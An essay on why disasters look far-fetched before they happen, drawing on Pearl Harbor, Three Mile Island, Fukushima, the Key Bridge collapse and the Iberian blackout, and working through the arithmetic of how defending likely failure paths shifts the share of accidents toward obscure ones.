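# Why disasters look contrived before they happen, and what that means for threat models

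## What "contrived" means here and where the idea comes from

On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at its base in Pearl Harbor, Hawaii. They destroyed or badly damaged eight battleships and ten other vessels and killed more than 2,300 American service members, according to *The Pearl Harbor Attack*, a chapter of the US Army's official history. President Roosevelt and his advisers had expected war with Japan, but they had not expected it to start in Hawaii.

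The attack illustrates a more general idea about disasters. People block the failures they expect, so the failures that still happen tend to happen in ways that would have sounded far-fetched to the same people a week earlier (the Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar wrote of the "impossible accident"). Anyone who guards against rare and severe failures, whether in a navy, a chemical plant or an AI laboratory, has to decide what to do with far-fetched stories, because some of them come true and there are too many to prepare for them all.

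### Schelling's circle

The economist Thomas Schelling stated the idea briefly in 1962, in his foreword to *Pearl Harbor*, a study by Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the research organisation RAND. Wohlstetter (1962) asked how a country that could read top-secret Japanese codes had so many warnings and still left its fleet unready. She worked from the 39 volumes of congressional hearings on the attack and, according to the History News Network, wrote with the danger of a surprise Soviet nuclear strike in mind. The Pentagon at first classified the book, so for a while she could not read her own research (RAND, *Roberta Wohlstetter*, 2019).

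Her answer turned on the difference between signals and noise. A signal is a sign that points to what the enemy is about to do, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or contradictory signs around it. In 1941 the signals lay scattered across several agencies, among other signs that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, and nobody at the centre put them together. They look obvious now because we know which ones mattered. (This is hindsight bias: once people know an outcome, they tend to think they could have predicted it.)

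Schelling was more interested in why people listen for the wrong signal. The US government had been about as expectant as governments get, he wrote in passages that the business blog SKMurphy (2018) reprints: "We just expected wrong." Officials had thought hard about a few obvious Japanese moves and had not hedged against the one Japan made. He blamed a habit of confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable, which runs like this:

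1. Planners have not thought seriously about some contingency, so it looks strange to them.
2. Because it looks strange, they judge it improbable.
3. Because they judge it improbable, they see no need to think seriously about it.

The first mistake is to infer that a strange contingency is improbable. How strange a Japanese raid on Pearl Harbor looked depended on what the planners had read about and rehearsed, while its probability depended on what Japanese admirals wanted and could do. The second mistake is to infer that an improbable contingency needs no thought. Planners do have to leave things out, and leaving out the improbable is sensible when little is at stake, but much less so when they could lose the Pacific Fleet. Working through a contingency is the main way to make it familiar, so the ones planners dismiss go on looking strange, and the circle is hard to leave.

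People had considered the raid, however. In a January 1941 letter to the Secretary of War, Frank Knox, the Secretary of the Navy, called it "easily possible" that a war with Japan would open with a surprise attack on the fleet or the base at Pearl Harbor (Knox 1941, *Exhibit No. 40 (Hart Inquiry)*). He ranked six dangers by importance and probability, with bombing from the air first, torpedo planes second and sabotage third. He judged the defences satisfactory against all but the two kinds of air attack.

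Then the idea faded. By late November General Walter Short, who commanded the Army in Hawaii, feared sabotage more than anything else, according to *The Pearl Harbor Attack*. He ordered the Army's planes bunched together so that guards could watch them more easily, which also made them easier to bomb. The two main airfields usually bunched their planes anyway. On 27 November Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet's commander, asked his war plans officer for the chances of a surprise raid on Oahu. The officer answered "none", and nobody in the room disagreed. The Navy Department's war warning that day told commanders to expect landings in the Philippines, Thailand or the Kra Peninsula, or possibly Borneo (the text is in *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, from OLLI at George Mason University). On the morning of the attack a radar crew detected the first wave some 130 miles out, but the Army's information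 centre had already closed for the day, and the lieutenant who happened to be there assumed the planes were American.

So "not considered" has to mean "not considered by the people deciding, when they decided". Schelling's circle then fits the case fairly well, but the raid also seemed improbable for reasons other than unfamiliarity. The commanders assumed that Japan would not risk its carriers while most of the American fleet was in or west of Hawaiian waters. Ford (1991), in *The Primary Purpose of National Estimating*, adds that officers thought the harbour was too shallow for Japanese air-dropped torpedoes because it was too shallow for American ones. Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor*, an article that the CIA later released, mostly blames a stereotype of the Japanese as imitators whose eyesight was too poor for flying and bombing.

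These explanations partly compete with Schelling's. A planner who has mistaken "strange" for "improbable" needs to work through the scenario, whereas one with a false belief about torpedoes needs to ask an engineer. In practice, working through the scenario often leads someone to ask the engineer. Japan's navy had found the shallow water a serious problem and solved it only in early October, by fixing wooden fins to the torpedoes. It also had to refuel a fleet in the middle of the Pacific and turn 16-inch shells into bombs. The Naval General Staff opposed the plan until at least late August and approved it only on 20 October. Anyone who had described all this to Kimmel over the summer would have seemed to be making it up.

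### A burglary, and some vocabulary

Suppose a homeowner who worries about burglars has two good locks on the front door and an alarm in the hall. One Friday a decorator leaves an upstairs window open to let the paint dry. The neighbours have been clearing their gutters, and their ladder is lying on the lawn. The owner goes away for the weekend and leaves the alarm off because the cat keeps triggering it. On Saturday night someone carries the ladder across, climbs in and takes the jewellery.

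What happened there is a *failure path*, a sequence of events and conditions that leads from normal operation to a loss. A *scenario* describes one failure path in as much detail as the describer chooses. "A burglar borrows next door's ladder and climbs through an open window" is a scenario, and so is the long version with the decorator and the cat. A *class of failures* is all the failure paths that share an outcome or a weak point. "Entry through an upstairs window" is a class that also includes burglars who use scaffolding or a drainpipe. Whether a danger sounds far-fetched can depend heavily on whether someone describes a scenario or a class. The story with the cat sounds silly, but "someone might get in upstairs" sounds plausible. An owner who shuts the upstairs windows guards against the story with the cat without having to think of it.

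A *defence* is anything that stops a failure path or limits its damage. The locks and the alarm are defences, and so are a rule about shutting windows and a neighbour who watches the street. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after counting the defences in place, and for this owner little of it is at the front door.

A *threat model* is a structured account of what could go wrong or who could attack, by which paths, and which defences address them. The owner's might cover the front and back doors but nothing upstairs. Knox's letter was also a threat model, and it correctly identified the residual risk eleven months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Besides listing six dangers, he described the defences against air attack and was frank about how thin they were. Oahu had only 36 Army fighters, and its sound locators could detect aircraft no more than four miles away.

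A scenario is *contrived-looking* if a competent planner, asked beforehand, would call it far-fetched because it needs unfamiliar or coinciding events. The burglary looks contrived mostly because the window, the ladder and the alarm all fall on one weekend. The raid on Pearl Harbor looked contrived mostly because so much of it was unfamiliar. The term does not imply that anybody contrived the scenario or that it is improbable.

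### Plausible and probable

A scenario's plausibility is how well the story fits what we know. Its probability is how strongly we should expect it given all the evidence, including dull evidence such as counts and engineering limits. A masked man who forces the front door at three in the morning is a very plausible burglar. A woman in office clothes who walks in through the back door at eleven in the morning, while the owner is gardening, is a less plausible one. We would need police records to find out which is more common, because imagining either burglar more vividly doesn't tell us how often such burglaries happen.

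Stories can make a future seem more or less likely than it is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a passage that a commenter quotes in the forum thread *seeking tangible examples of ai catastrophes*, suggests that if films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we will overestimate the likelihood of the ones that make a good story. Those futures feel familiar, and by the same logic a future with almost no plot will feel less realistic than it should.

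Plausibility still has some value as a guide. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes on reasoning and AI, grants that dismissing claims that seem absurd usually works, since most objects do not fall upward. Helium balloons do, though, and someone who knows the physics should trust the calculation over the impression of absurdity. Yudkowsky adds that the habit also misleads people when they let it override abstract evidence, such as study results, and when the surface rules change over the period in question, as they tend to over fifty years of technological change. He claims that for the last few centuries people would have predicted the future better by saying "I don't know" than by crying "Absurd!"

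One commenter on the essay reasonably doubted this. The absurd things that came true are a self-selected sample. A fair test of the habit would have to include all the absurd predictions from 1900 that stayed absurd, and hardly anyone remembers those. The commenter also distinguished two meanings of "absurd", which can describe a claim that lacks surface plausibility or one whose probability is tiny. A lack of surface plausibility is some evidence that a claim is improbable, but for a forecast about the distant future, it is never enough by itself to justify calling the probability tiny.

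Kimmel's war plans officer gave the "tiny" kind of answer. Schelling granted that the raid was an improbable choice but added that it was "not all that improbable", because the probability depended on what one took as given. War with the United States was itself a long shot for Japan, but once Japan had decided on war, the raid hardly looked reckless. By late November Washington thought war all but certain, so the chance that mattered in Hawaii was the chance of a raid given a war, which was a good deal higher than the strangeness of the story suggested.

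### Three claims, and one that does not follow

The idea that disasters look contrived beforehand is really three claims, and they need different kinds of support:

- (a) Defended systems fail mostly by unexpected paths.
- (b) Those paths look contrived beforehand.
- (c) Planners should therefore not discard scenarios merely for looking contrived.

Claim (a) is about frequency, and it covers only systems that somebody defends. An undefended system can be attacked in the obvious way, as when a burglar enters an unlocked house by the front door. Pearl Harbor alone cannot justify the word "mostly". That requires a count of disasters, including the unremarkable ones that everyone saw coming. Claim (b) could be false even if (a) is true, because an unexpected path need not look contrived. If the owner has forgotten that the house has a cellar hatch, a burglary through it would be unexpected, but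 the owner would have found it plausible if someone had mentioned the hatch beforehand. Claim (c) is advice, and the word "merely" is important in it because a planner may still drop a scenario if physics rules it out, an existing defence covers it, or the loss would be small.

A scenario is not likely just because it looks contrived, though people who accept (a) and (b) are apt to infer that it is. Suppose every burglary last year on a street of well-locked houses came by a route the owners would have laughed at. The owners could invent a thousand more laughable routes, and burglars would use almost none of them. Last year's burglaries give the owners a reason to look beyond the front door, but no reason to expect any particular laughable route. Another commenter on *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* makes the point with a line from the astronomer Carl Sagan, that people laughed at Columbus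 and the Wright brothers, but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown.

Claim (c) can do without the stronger claim, because it asks planners for attention and not for belief. Ford shows what this could look like. He composed an imaginary intelligence estimate for 4 December 1941, using warning signs that various American officers really knew about at the time. Most of his imaginary analysts think a near-term attack on American targets unlikely. A minority puts the chance of attacks on the Philippines and Hawaii at even or better. All of them nonetheless agree to send both commands an urgent warning and to make the commanders report back on what they have done about it. Where an off-chance event would be momentous, Ford argues, analysts must flag it and policymakers must plan for it, whatever they think the most probable future is. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National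 Security Crises*, come to a similar view with a formal model of the same weeks: the probabilities of the different attacks were relatively low, but the consequences were bad enough that reasoning about them could have been valuable to the people in charge. (Ford, of course, picked his warning signs knowing how the story ended. His estimate is better as an illustration of the principle than as evidence that anyone in 1941 could have written it, and he says himself that no mechanism existed to bring the pieces together.)

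Not everyone thinks that taking strange possibilities seriously is the cure. Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* compares intelligence failures with successes and finds that precise, tactical-level intelligence mattered more to success than greater imagination. Knox's letter tends to support this. The Navy had imagined the raid in January and put it at the top of its list of dangers, but the December attack still badly damaged the fleet. Keeping a strange scenario on the list takes little effort and achieves little by itself. Someone then has to act on it, for example by finding out how deep a Japanese torpedo runs and keeping the information centre open past seven in the morning.

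## Four disasters as a planner would have seen them beforehand

At Pearl Harbor, an enemy deliberately chose a surprising path of attack. Nobody was trying to cause the nuclear meltdowns in Pennsylvania in 1979 and Japan in 2011, the bridge collapse in Baltimore in 2024, or the blackout across Spain and Portugal in 2025. All four systems failed despite serious defences, and investigators later reconstructed each failure almost minute by minute. Their reports let us work out how each event would have sounded to a planner a year earlier, and how much of it somebody already knew.

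### Three Mile Island, 1979

American reactor designers in the 1970s worried most about a large pipe break. In a reactor like those at Three Mile Island, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. If a big pipe snaps, most of that water is gone within a minute or so and the fuel soon overheats. No operator could react in time, so the designers made the emergency cooling pumps start automatically, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concentrated its safety reviews on whether those pumps could keep the core cool enough. A small leak is much slower, so operators have time to intervene, and what they do can make it better or worse.

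*The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the local watchdog group TMIA's reprint of the official account, puts the start of the accident at 36 seconds after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. Unit 2 was running at 97 percent power when the pumps that fed its steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam, as it should. Thirteen seconds in, the pressure had fallen and the valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the power holding the valve open was off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut, and it went on leaking for two hours and 22 minutes.

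Meanwhile the backup feedwater pumps had started, but someone had left a valve closed on each of their two lines, and for eight minutes no water got through. Two lights showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one and nobody noticed the other. The emergency cooling pumps also started automatically and would have saved the core. But the operators judged how much water the reactor held by the level in a tank called the pressuriser, and that level was rising because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into the tank. They had been trained never to let it fill completely. Worried that there was too much water, they throttled the pumps, and the core began to run dry.

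Written down in 1978 as a scenario, this might read:

> A relief valve sticks open, but the operators think it is shut because of a misleading indicator light. They also think, from a gauge reading, that the reactor is too full when it is emptying, so they turn down the emergency cooling that has just started automatically.

A planner whose main worry was a snapped pipe could easily have rejected it. It needs a broken valve, two misleading instruments and a trained crew doing the wrong thing, and it starts with a pump fault of a fairly routine kind. President Carter's inquiry, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), reported that October under its chairman, John Kemeny. It put the accident down to "a series of human, institutional, and mechanical failures". The operators' training was deficient, the President's Commission found, and their mistakes turned what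 should have been a minor incident into a serious one. (The sociologist Charles Perrow later built a theory of accidents around the case.)

Most of the scenario had already happened. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The event did little harm because the reactor was at only 9 percent power and someone closed a second valve behind the stuck one after about twenty minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in an internal memo that at full power the same event could well have uncovered the core. Both the company and the NRC investigated, but neither told the operators of other plants what to do if it happened to them.

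The engineer had therefore foreseen the central part of the path, as well as the general class of small leaks that operators misread. He could not have known about the closed feedwater valves or the tag, but his warning did not depend on them. In 1978 the scenario would have looked much less contrived to someone who had read the memo, much as the raid on Pearl Harbor looked different to people who remembered Knox's letter.

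### Fukushima, 2011

The builders of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, cut its site down from a cliff about 35 metres high. According to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the International Atomic Energy Agency's report, the designers planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that the wave from a huge earthquake in Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. They had no records of big earthquakes directly offshore and assumed none would happen. Seawalls protected the site against waves of up to 5.5 metres.

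The plant was strong against earthquakes. On 11 March 2011 the ground under most of the reactors shook considerably harder than the designers had allowed for, but the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had damaged the main safety equipment. As planned, the three running reactors shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started when the earthquake cut the power lines to the plant.

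The first wave arrived about forty minutes later, and the seawalls held it back. Ten minutes after that, another wave ran up to 14 or 15 metres. It wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled most of the generators and then flooded the buildings. Three of the plant's thirteen emergency generators were cooled by air, which gave some protection against the loss of the pumps. Two of those three appeared to come through the flood unharmed, but the water ruined their switchgear, which was in a basement. Only one of the thirteen generators, at Unit 6, kept running. The water also reached the batteries or their connections in three units. The operators there lost their instruments, and they had no written procedure for working without them.

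The operators of Unit 1 had further bad luck with its emergency cooler, an isolation condenser that worked by gravity and needed no pump. After the earthquake it cooled the reactor so fast that they kept switching it off and on, as their procedures required. It happened to be off when the wave struck. The loss of battery power then closed another set of valves, by design, and the cooler did not work when the operators later tried to restart it. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

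A scenario for a planning meeting in 2010 would have gone roughly like this:

> An earthquake bigger than Japanese scientists think possible here cuts the plant off from the grid. The operators correctly switch off the only cooling system that needs no pump. Just after that, fifty minutes after the earthquake, a wave more than twice as high as the seawall disables twelve of the thirteen generators and the batteries of three of the six reactors.

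The Fukushima scenario involves a large conjunction, a set of events and conditions that must all hold for the loss to occur. The conjunction is less unlikely than it looks because most of its parts have one origin. The earthquake caused the wave, and the wave reached pumps, generators, switchgear and batteries together because they all stood low and near the sea. Engineers call an event or condition that disables several defences at once a common cause. A planner who assumed that the thirteen generators would fail independently would have badly underestimated the chance of their failing together.

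TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, had estimated a wave of about this size in a trial calculation between 2007 and 2009. The calculation assumed, based on the work of a government earthquake research body, that a magnitude 8.3 earthquake could occur off Fukushima. It gave a run-up of around 15 metres, which would flood the main buildings. TEPCO and the regulator decided the matter needed more study. In March 2011 Japan's society of civil engineers was still reviewing the underlying models, and TEPCO had done nothing in the meantime to keep water away from the generators.

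The trial calculation was one of several estimates TEPCO had. In 2009 the company got 6.1 metres using the method that the civil engineers had published, and it raised some pump motors in response. TEPCO says that estimates based on work by two prefectures were also no higher than its own figure, and that the trial calculation was part of an internal investigation into how to handle the research body's opinion. A manager in 2009 could honestly have thought the 15-metre estimate was an outlier.

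But floods had by then disabled or threatened safety equipment at several nuclear plants. The IAEA lists a storm surge at Le Blayais in France in 1999, the tsunami that flooded seawater pumps at Madras in India in 2004, and a burst fire main at another TEPCO plant in 2007. These floods had different causes, but flooding itself was a well-known hazard. Even a manager who thought a 15-metre wave quite unlikely could have moved some switchgear upstairs while the experts argued about the risk.

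The trial calculation also assumed an earthquake of magnitude 8.3, which was too small. The real one had a magnitude of 9.0 and released roughly eleven times as much energy. Japanese scientists had not considered an earthquake that large credible at that spot, although earthquakes of that size had struck Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, on the edges of the same ocean. The calculation still got the height of the water about right, which was what anyone protecting a generator needed to know.

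### The Key Bridge, 2024

The Francis Scott Key Bridge carried a four-lane road over the shipping channel into Baltimore. It opened in 1977, and its design code contained nothing about ships hitting bridges. The builders protected the two main piers anyway. They surrounded each pier with a fender of timber and crushable concrete, and they built four free-standing concrete cylinders nearby, called dolphins, to stop or deflect a stray ship.

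The fender protected the pier in 1980, when the *Blue Nagoya*, a 390-foot container ship, lost its steering about 600 yards from the bridge and hit Pier 17. The impact destroyed the fender but caused only minor surface damage to the pier. Engineers rebuilt the fender to the original design. By 2024 ships had become too large for it. The *Dali* was 984 feet long and displaced about ten times as much water as the *Blue Nagoya*.

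The container ship *Dali* left Baltimore for Sri Lanka shortly after midnight on 26 March 2024. One wire in its main switchboard was not fully in its socket because the wire's label, a printed plastic sleeve, sat too far along and covered the collar at the wire's end. This was a latent fault, a flaw with no visible effect until other events make it matter. The times below come from the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025).

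| Time (a.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:25:00 | The wire loses contact, a circuit breaker opens, and the ship loses most of its power and its steering about 3,200 feet from the bridge. |
| 1:25:08 | The main engine shuts itself down because its cooling-water pump has no power. |
| 1:25:58 | The electrician closes the breakers by hand and power returns. On the automatic setting this would have taken about 10 seconds. |
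| 1:26:10 | The emergency generator connects after 70 seconds. The rules allow 45. |
| 1:27:04 | The two running generators, short of fuel because their fuel pump cannot restart by itself, drop out. The ship goes dark again. |
| 1:27:36 | Power returns a second time, but the main engine is still off. |
| 1:27:55 | A crewman at the bow reports that he cannot release the anchor. |
| 1:29:09 | The ship hits Pier 17 at 6.4 knots. |

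The force was more than four times what the pier could bear. Police officers happened to be at both ends of the bridge because of night-time roadworks, and they stopped traffic about 48 seconds before the impact. Seven workers and an inspector were on the bridge for the same roadworks, and six of the workers died.

The scenario practically parodies itself:

> A label sits slightly too far along one wire in a ship's switchboard, and a motorway bridge falls into the harbour.

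The longer version also includes the fuel pump, which was meant for flushing out pipes but which the crew was using to feed the generators. The same arrangement had caused a blackout in port the day before. No one planning for the safety of a bridge could have found the wire. Even for investigators who knew that something had failed, the search was like "hunting for a loose rivet on the Eiffel Tower", said the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy (Insurance Journal, *Single Loose Wire Led to Blackout That Caused Dali Crash*, 2025). The NTSB thinks routine inspection with a heat-sensing camera might have caught it, but the ship's operator was responsible for that.

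The owner of the bridge had no need to know about wires. Since 1991 American highway officials have had a standard method for estimating how often a ship will bring down a given bridge. For each pier and each type of ship, it multiplies five quantities:

*collapses per year = (ships passing) × (chance that a ship goes off course) × (chance that an off-course ship hits the pier) × (chance that the hit causes a collapse) × (a factor for protection such as dolphins)*

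Adding up the results gives the figure for the whole bridge. A ship may go off course because of a label, a drunk helmsman or a gust of wind, and the figure covers all of these. The method deals with the general event, "a large ship hits the bridge", without specifying what leads to it.

After the collapse, the NTSB used recent ship traffic to calculate a risk of 0.002921 collapses a year, or about one in 340. That was almost thirty times the guideline for a bridge as important as this one, which was 0.0001, or one in 10,000. It also exceeded the looser guideline of one in 1,000 for ordinary bridges. If the risk had stayed at that level for thirty years, the chance of losing the bridge would have been about 8 percent. A planner who had done this calculation in 2023 would have been right to expect the bridge to stand through 2024, but the risk was strikingly high for a structure that 34,000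 vehicles crossed every day.

The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the bridge, had never done the calculation. No law required it to, because the bridge was older than the method, but the guidelines recommended the calculation for older bridges. At a meeting of Baltimore's harbour safety committee in March 2006, the authority's representative said the bridge was not designed to withstand a large ship, and the subject came up again at several later meetings.

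The authority rejects the criticism. In a statement to CBS News, it called the disaster "the sole fault of the DALI" and pointed out that the bridge had complied with its federal permits. That may be a fair claim about blame, because the *Dali*'s operator could have prevented the blackout and the authority could not, but it is a poor threat model. A bridge owner cannot inspect the switchboard of every ship that passes, so it has good reason to protect the piers. The owner of the Delaware Memorial Bridge, some sixty miles away, commissioned studies of its own pier protection in 2019 and chose to add eight dolphins, each 80 feet across. As far as anyone knows, it did so without imagining that a badly placed label could lead a ship to hit a bridge. The cost was about $90 million to $100 million, though the NTSB cautions that such costs do not carry over from one bridge to another.

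Loss of power was a factor in only 15 (4.6 percent) of the bridge strikes by large vessels in the NTSB's table for 2002 to 2023, far fewer than problems with manoeuvring. A planner who tried to prevent only the most likely cause would have worked on ship handling.

### The Iberian blackout, 2025

The usual emergency on an electricity grid is a shortage of power. A large power station fails, the remaining ones cannot keep up, and the frequency of the alternating current starts to fall. Grid operators defend against this with automatic load shedding, which quickly disconnects some customers to save the supply for the rest. Load shedding operated in both Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, but the problem that day was excessive voltage, which load shedding does not correct.

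In an alternating-current grid, some energy moves back and forth between the lines and the equipment without doing useful work. Engineers call this reactive power. Lightly loaded power lines tend to produce it, which raises the voltage, while machines that absorb it hold the local voltage down. Someone therefore has to keep absorbing reactive power and adjust the amount as conditions change.

According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of Europe's grid operators, the voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably at 10:30 that morning. The grid also had spells of oscillation, in which power swings back and forth across long distances. Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations with an agreed procedure. The procedure also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage slightly, though it stayed within the permitted range.

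Spain had large coils, called shunt reactors, for absorbing reactive power. Operators had disconnected some of them during the oscillations, when the voltage was dipping, and staff had to reconnect them manually, which took time. At 12:32 about 58 percent of the coils' capacity was in use.

Then generators started to drop out. At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 megawatts of wind and solar generation near Granada. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and one second after that another 928 megawatts across several provinces. The generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage for the remaining generators and triggered more disconnections, according to Power Magazine. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the loss near Granada, the ordinary lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Nearly 60 million people on the peninsula lost power, and the last of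 them got it back after about 17 hours, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

Load shedding may well have made things slightly worse, since cutting off customers leaves the lines emptier still. A planner in 2024 might have received this:

> Operators follow standard procedure to calm an oscillation in the grid, and the voltage gradually rises. Wind and solar plants disconnect to protect themselves, and each disconnection raises the voltage for the plants still connected. The emergency system then cuts off customers, as though the problem were a power shortage.

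The evidence that anybody had foreseen this is weaker than in the other three cases. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls it the first blackout of its kind in Europe, and the panel's briefing contains nothing comparable to the memo on Davis-Besse or the 15-metre wave. Power engineers certainly knew that voltage can rise too far, which is why the grid had coils, voltage limits and switches that disconnect generators at high voltage. They would have needed a further step to see that the switches, which protect each generator from the grid, could together bring the grid down.

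However, a planner could have found the contributing conditions beforehand. Spain allowed its main network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, close to the level at which generators disconnect, while Portugal's limit was 420. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Conventional power stations were supposed to help control the voltage, but the rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and stations that fell short faced no penalty. An engineer could have put all this into a computer model and looked for a cascade.

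But with the official values, the model might have made the grid look safer than it was, because the panel found that many generators had protection settings that differed from the official requirements or did not suit the needs of the system. The phrase "could have been calculated" therefore fits the Key Bridge but only partly fits the Iberian grid.

The panel found no single root cause. In its press release, ENTSO-E (2026) lists the oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differing practices and the disconnections as interacting factors. Some commentators offered simpler explanations, that Spain had too much renewable energy or too little inertia (the steadying effect of heavy spinning machines), but UKERC rejects both. These explanations were familiar because people had been arguing about renewables and blackouts for years. Blackouts caused by excess voltage are now familiar too. A month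 after the Iberian report, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E panel had traced a blackout in North Macedonia to excess voltage.

### Strange paths, familiar classes

A planner shown any of the four scenarios in full would probably have found it far-fetched, but would have found the corresponding classes rather ordinary: operators misread a small leak, the sea floods the basement, a ship hits the bridge, the voltage goes too high. In each case somebody knew of the class beforehand, but how much more they knew varied a great deal. At Three Mile Island, an engineer had worked out the core of the sequence. At Fukushima, the operator had an estimate of the wave's height. In Baltimore, the bridge's owner had a method for assessing the risk but never applied it. In Spain, people knew the separate pieces but apparently hadn't put them together.

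A class of disaster is useful only if someone can act on it. After any disaster, one can choose a class so broad that everybody foresaw it, such as "something goes wrong at a nuclear plant", and then blame the planners for ignoring it. "A large ship hits Pier 17" is useful because an engineer can work out how strong the pier has to be. "The operators may misread a small leak" is useful too, because they can be told to leave the emergency pumps alone until they are sure. "Voltage too high" is more doubtful, because Spain already had defences against it. A narrower class, such as "generators disconnect one after another because of high voltage", would have been more useful.

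Foreseeing the class of disaster did not prevent any of the four. Organisations that could have acted on the memo, the trial calculation and the harbour committee's minutes had them in their possession. This fits Dahl's doubts that imagination can prevent surprise. At least three of these disasters were therefore failures to follow up a warning as much as failures of imagination.

These four cases can illustrate the pattern but can't show how common it is, because they were chosen to fit it. They are also among the most thoroughly investigated failures of their kind, and thorough investigation makes events look contrived. A second-by-second account of an ordinary car crash would include a late start, a dropped phone and a badly parked van. We also can't tell from these cases how many other memos and trial calculations warned of disasters that never came. The word "mostly" in claim (a) still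 needs a proper count to support it, including all the ships that hit bridges because someone steered them badly.

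## How guarding the likely failures leaves the unlikely ones

Arithmetic alone gives a reason to expect well-defended systems to fail mostly by unexpected paths. Good defences prevent most accidents that would come by familiar paths but few of the others, so the others make up a growing share of those that still happen. If every house on a street gets better front-door locks, there will be fewer burglaries, but a larger proportion will be through upstairs windows, even if window break-ins are no more frequent than before.

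### The selection effect in numbers

Suppose that failure path *i* would cause *hᵢ* accidents a year if nobody guarded it, and that its defences stop a fraction *dᵢ* of them. Accidents by that path then arrive at a yearly rate of

*hᵢ × (1 − dᵢ)*

and the sum over all the paths is the accident rate of the whole system.

A hypothetical chemical plant has ten obvious failure paths, each of which would cause an accident about once in ten years (0.1 a year), and a thousand obscure ones, each of which would cause an accident once in 100,000 years (0.00001 a year). Without defences, the obvious paths would together cause one accident a year and the obscure paths 0.01, or about 1 percent of the total. The managers sensibly spend their whole safety budget on the obvious paths. The table shows the results for defences of different quality.

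| Obvious-path accidents stopped | Accidents a year, obvious paths | Accidents a year, obscure paths | Total | Obscure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 99% |

If the defences stop 99.9 percent of accidents by the obvious paths, the plant has an accident about every 91 years instead of every year. Of the remaining accidents, 91 percent come by paths the managers left unguarded. An inquiry into one of these accidents would very likely find an unguarded path and might well blame the managers for it. But if they had blocked all thousand obscure paths and ignored the obvious ones, the plant would still have an accident every year.

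Obscure paths cause most of the accidents only when the defences on the obvious paths are very good. The fraction that gets past those defences must be smaller than the ratio of obscure to obvious accidents without any defences. Here that ratio is 0.01 to 1, so the defences must stop more than 99 percent. If they stop 90 percent, which many people would call decent protection, ten out of eleven accidents still come by the obvious paths. So claim (a) can hold for a nuclear plant but not for a building site.

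We can also use the table to decide what to do next. Raising the defences on the obvious paths from 99.9 to 99.99 percent would prevent 0.0009 accidents a year. A measure that halved the accidents from all the obscure paths, such as a basin that contains a spill whatever its cause, would prevent 0.005 a year, more than five times as many. Blocking a single obscure path would prevent at most 0.00001 a year.

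Real managers don't have these numbers, and estimating the total for paths nobody has listed is hard. With a hundred obscure paths instead of a thousand, the accidents that get past the 99.9 percent defences would split evenly between obvious and obscure. The formula also treats the natural rates as fixed, which is reasonable for storms and worn valves but not for attackers, who can look for the unguarded path. It also leaves out any new paths that the defences create, as the generators' switches did on the Iberian grid.

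These managers judged every probability correctly, unlike Schelling's planners, who mistook the unfamiliar for the improbable. If one of the thousand neglected paths only seemed improbable because it was unfamiliar, and its actual rate was 0.05 a year, it would cause about five times as many accidents as all the other obscure paths together. A disaster by an unguarded path is therefore some evidence that the planners misjudged it, but planners who misjudged nothing would also have most of their accidents by unguarded paths, because they guard the likely ones.

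### "Contrived, therefore likely"

Most accidents at well-run plants, including this one, happen in ways that people would have laughed at beforehand, but that doesn't make any particular laughable scenario likely. Suppose someone at the plant proposes a scenario in which a gull drops a fish onto a transformer while the duty engineer is stuck in a lift. If a colleague laughs, the proposer can't use the general pattern as a reason to expect this accident.

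The 91 percent is the combined share of a thousand paths. If the gull is one of them, its chance of causing an accident this year is 1 in 100,000, the same as before any defences were installed. Defending the obvious paths raised the gull's share of the accidents without changing how often it causes them. Even if the managers learned only that an accident had just happened, they should put the chance that the gull caused it at only about 1 in 1,100. Similarly, nearly every lottery jackpot goes to a ticket that was extremely unlikely to win, which is no reason to expect any particular ticket to win.

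Each guarded obvious path still causes 0.0001 accidents a year, ten times as many as the gull. A manager who had to bet on a single path should therefore pick an obvious one, even though the next accident will probably be obscure. An obscure path becomes likelier than an obvious one only when the defences stop more than 99.99 percent of the accidents the obvious path would otherwise cause, and the obscure path's chance is still 1 in 100,000 a year.

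The opposite mistake is just as easy. A manager could go through all thousand obscure paths, correctly judge each one negligible, and conclude that the plant's risk comes from the ten obvious paths. The manager would then estimate 0.001 accidents a year when the true figure is 0.011, because the obscure paths together add 0.01.

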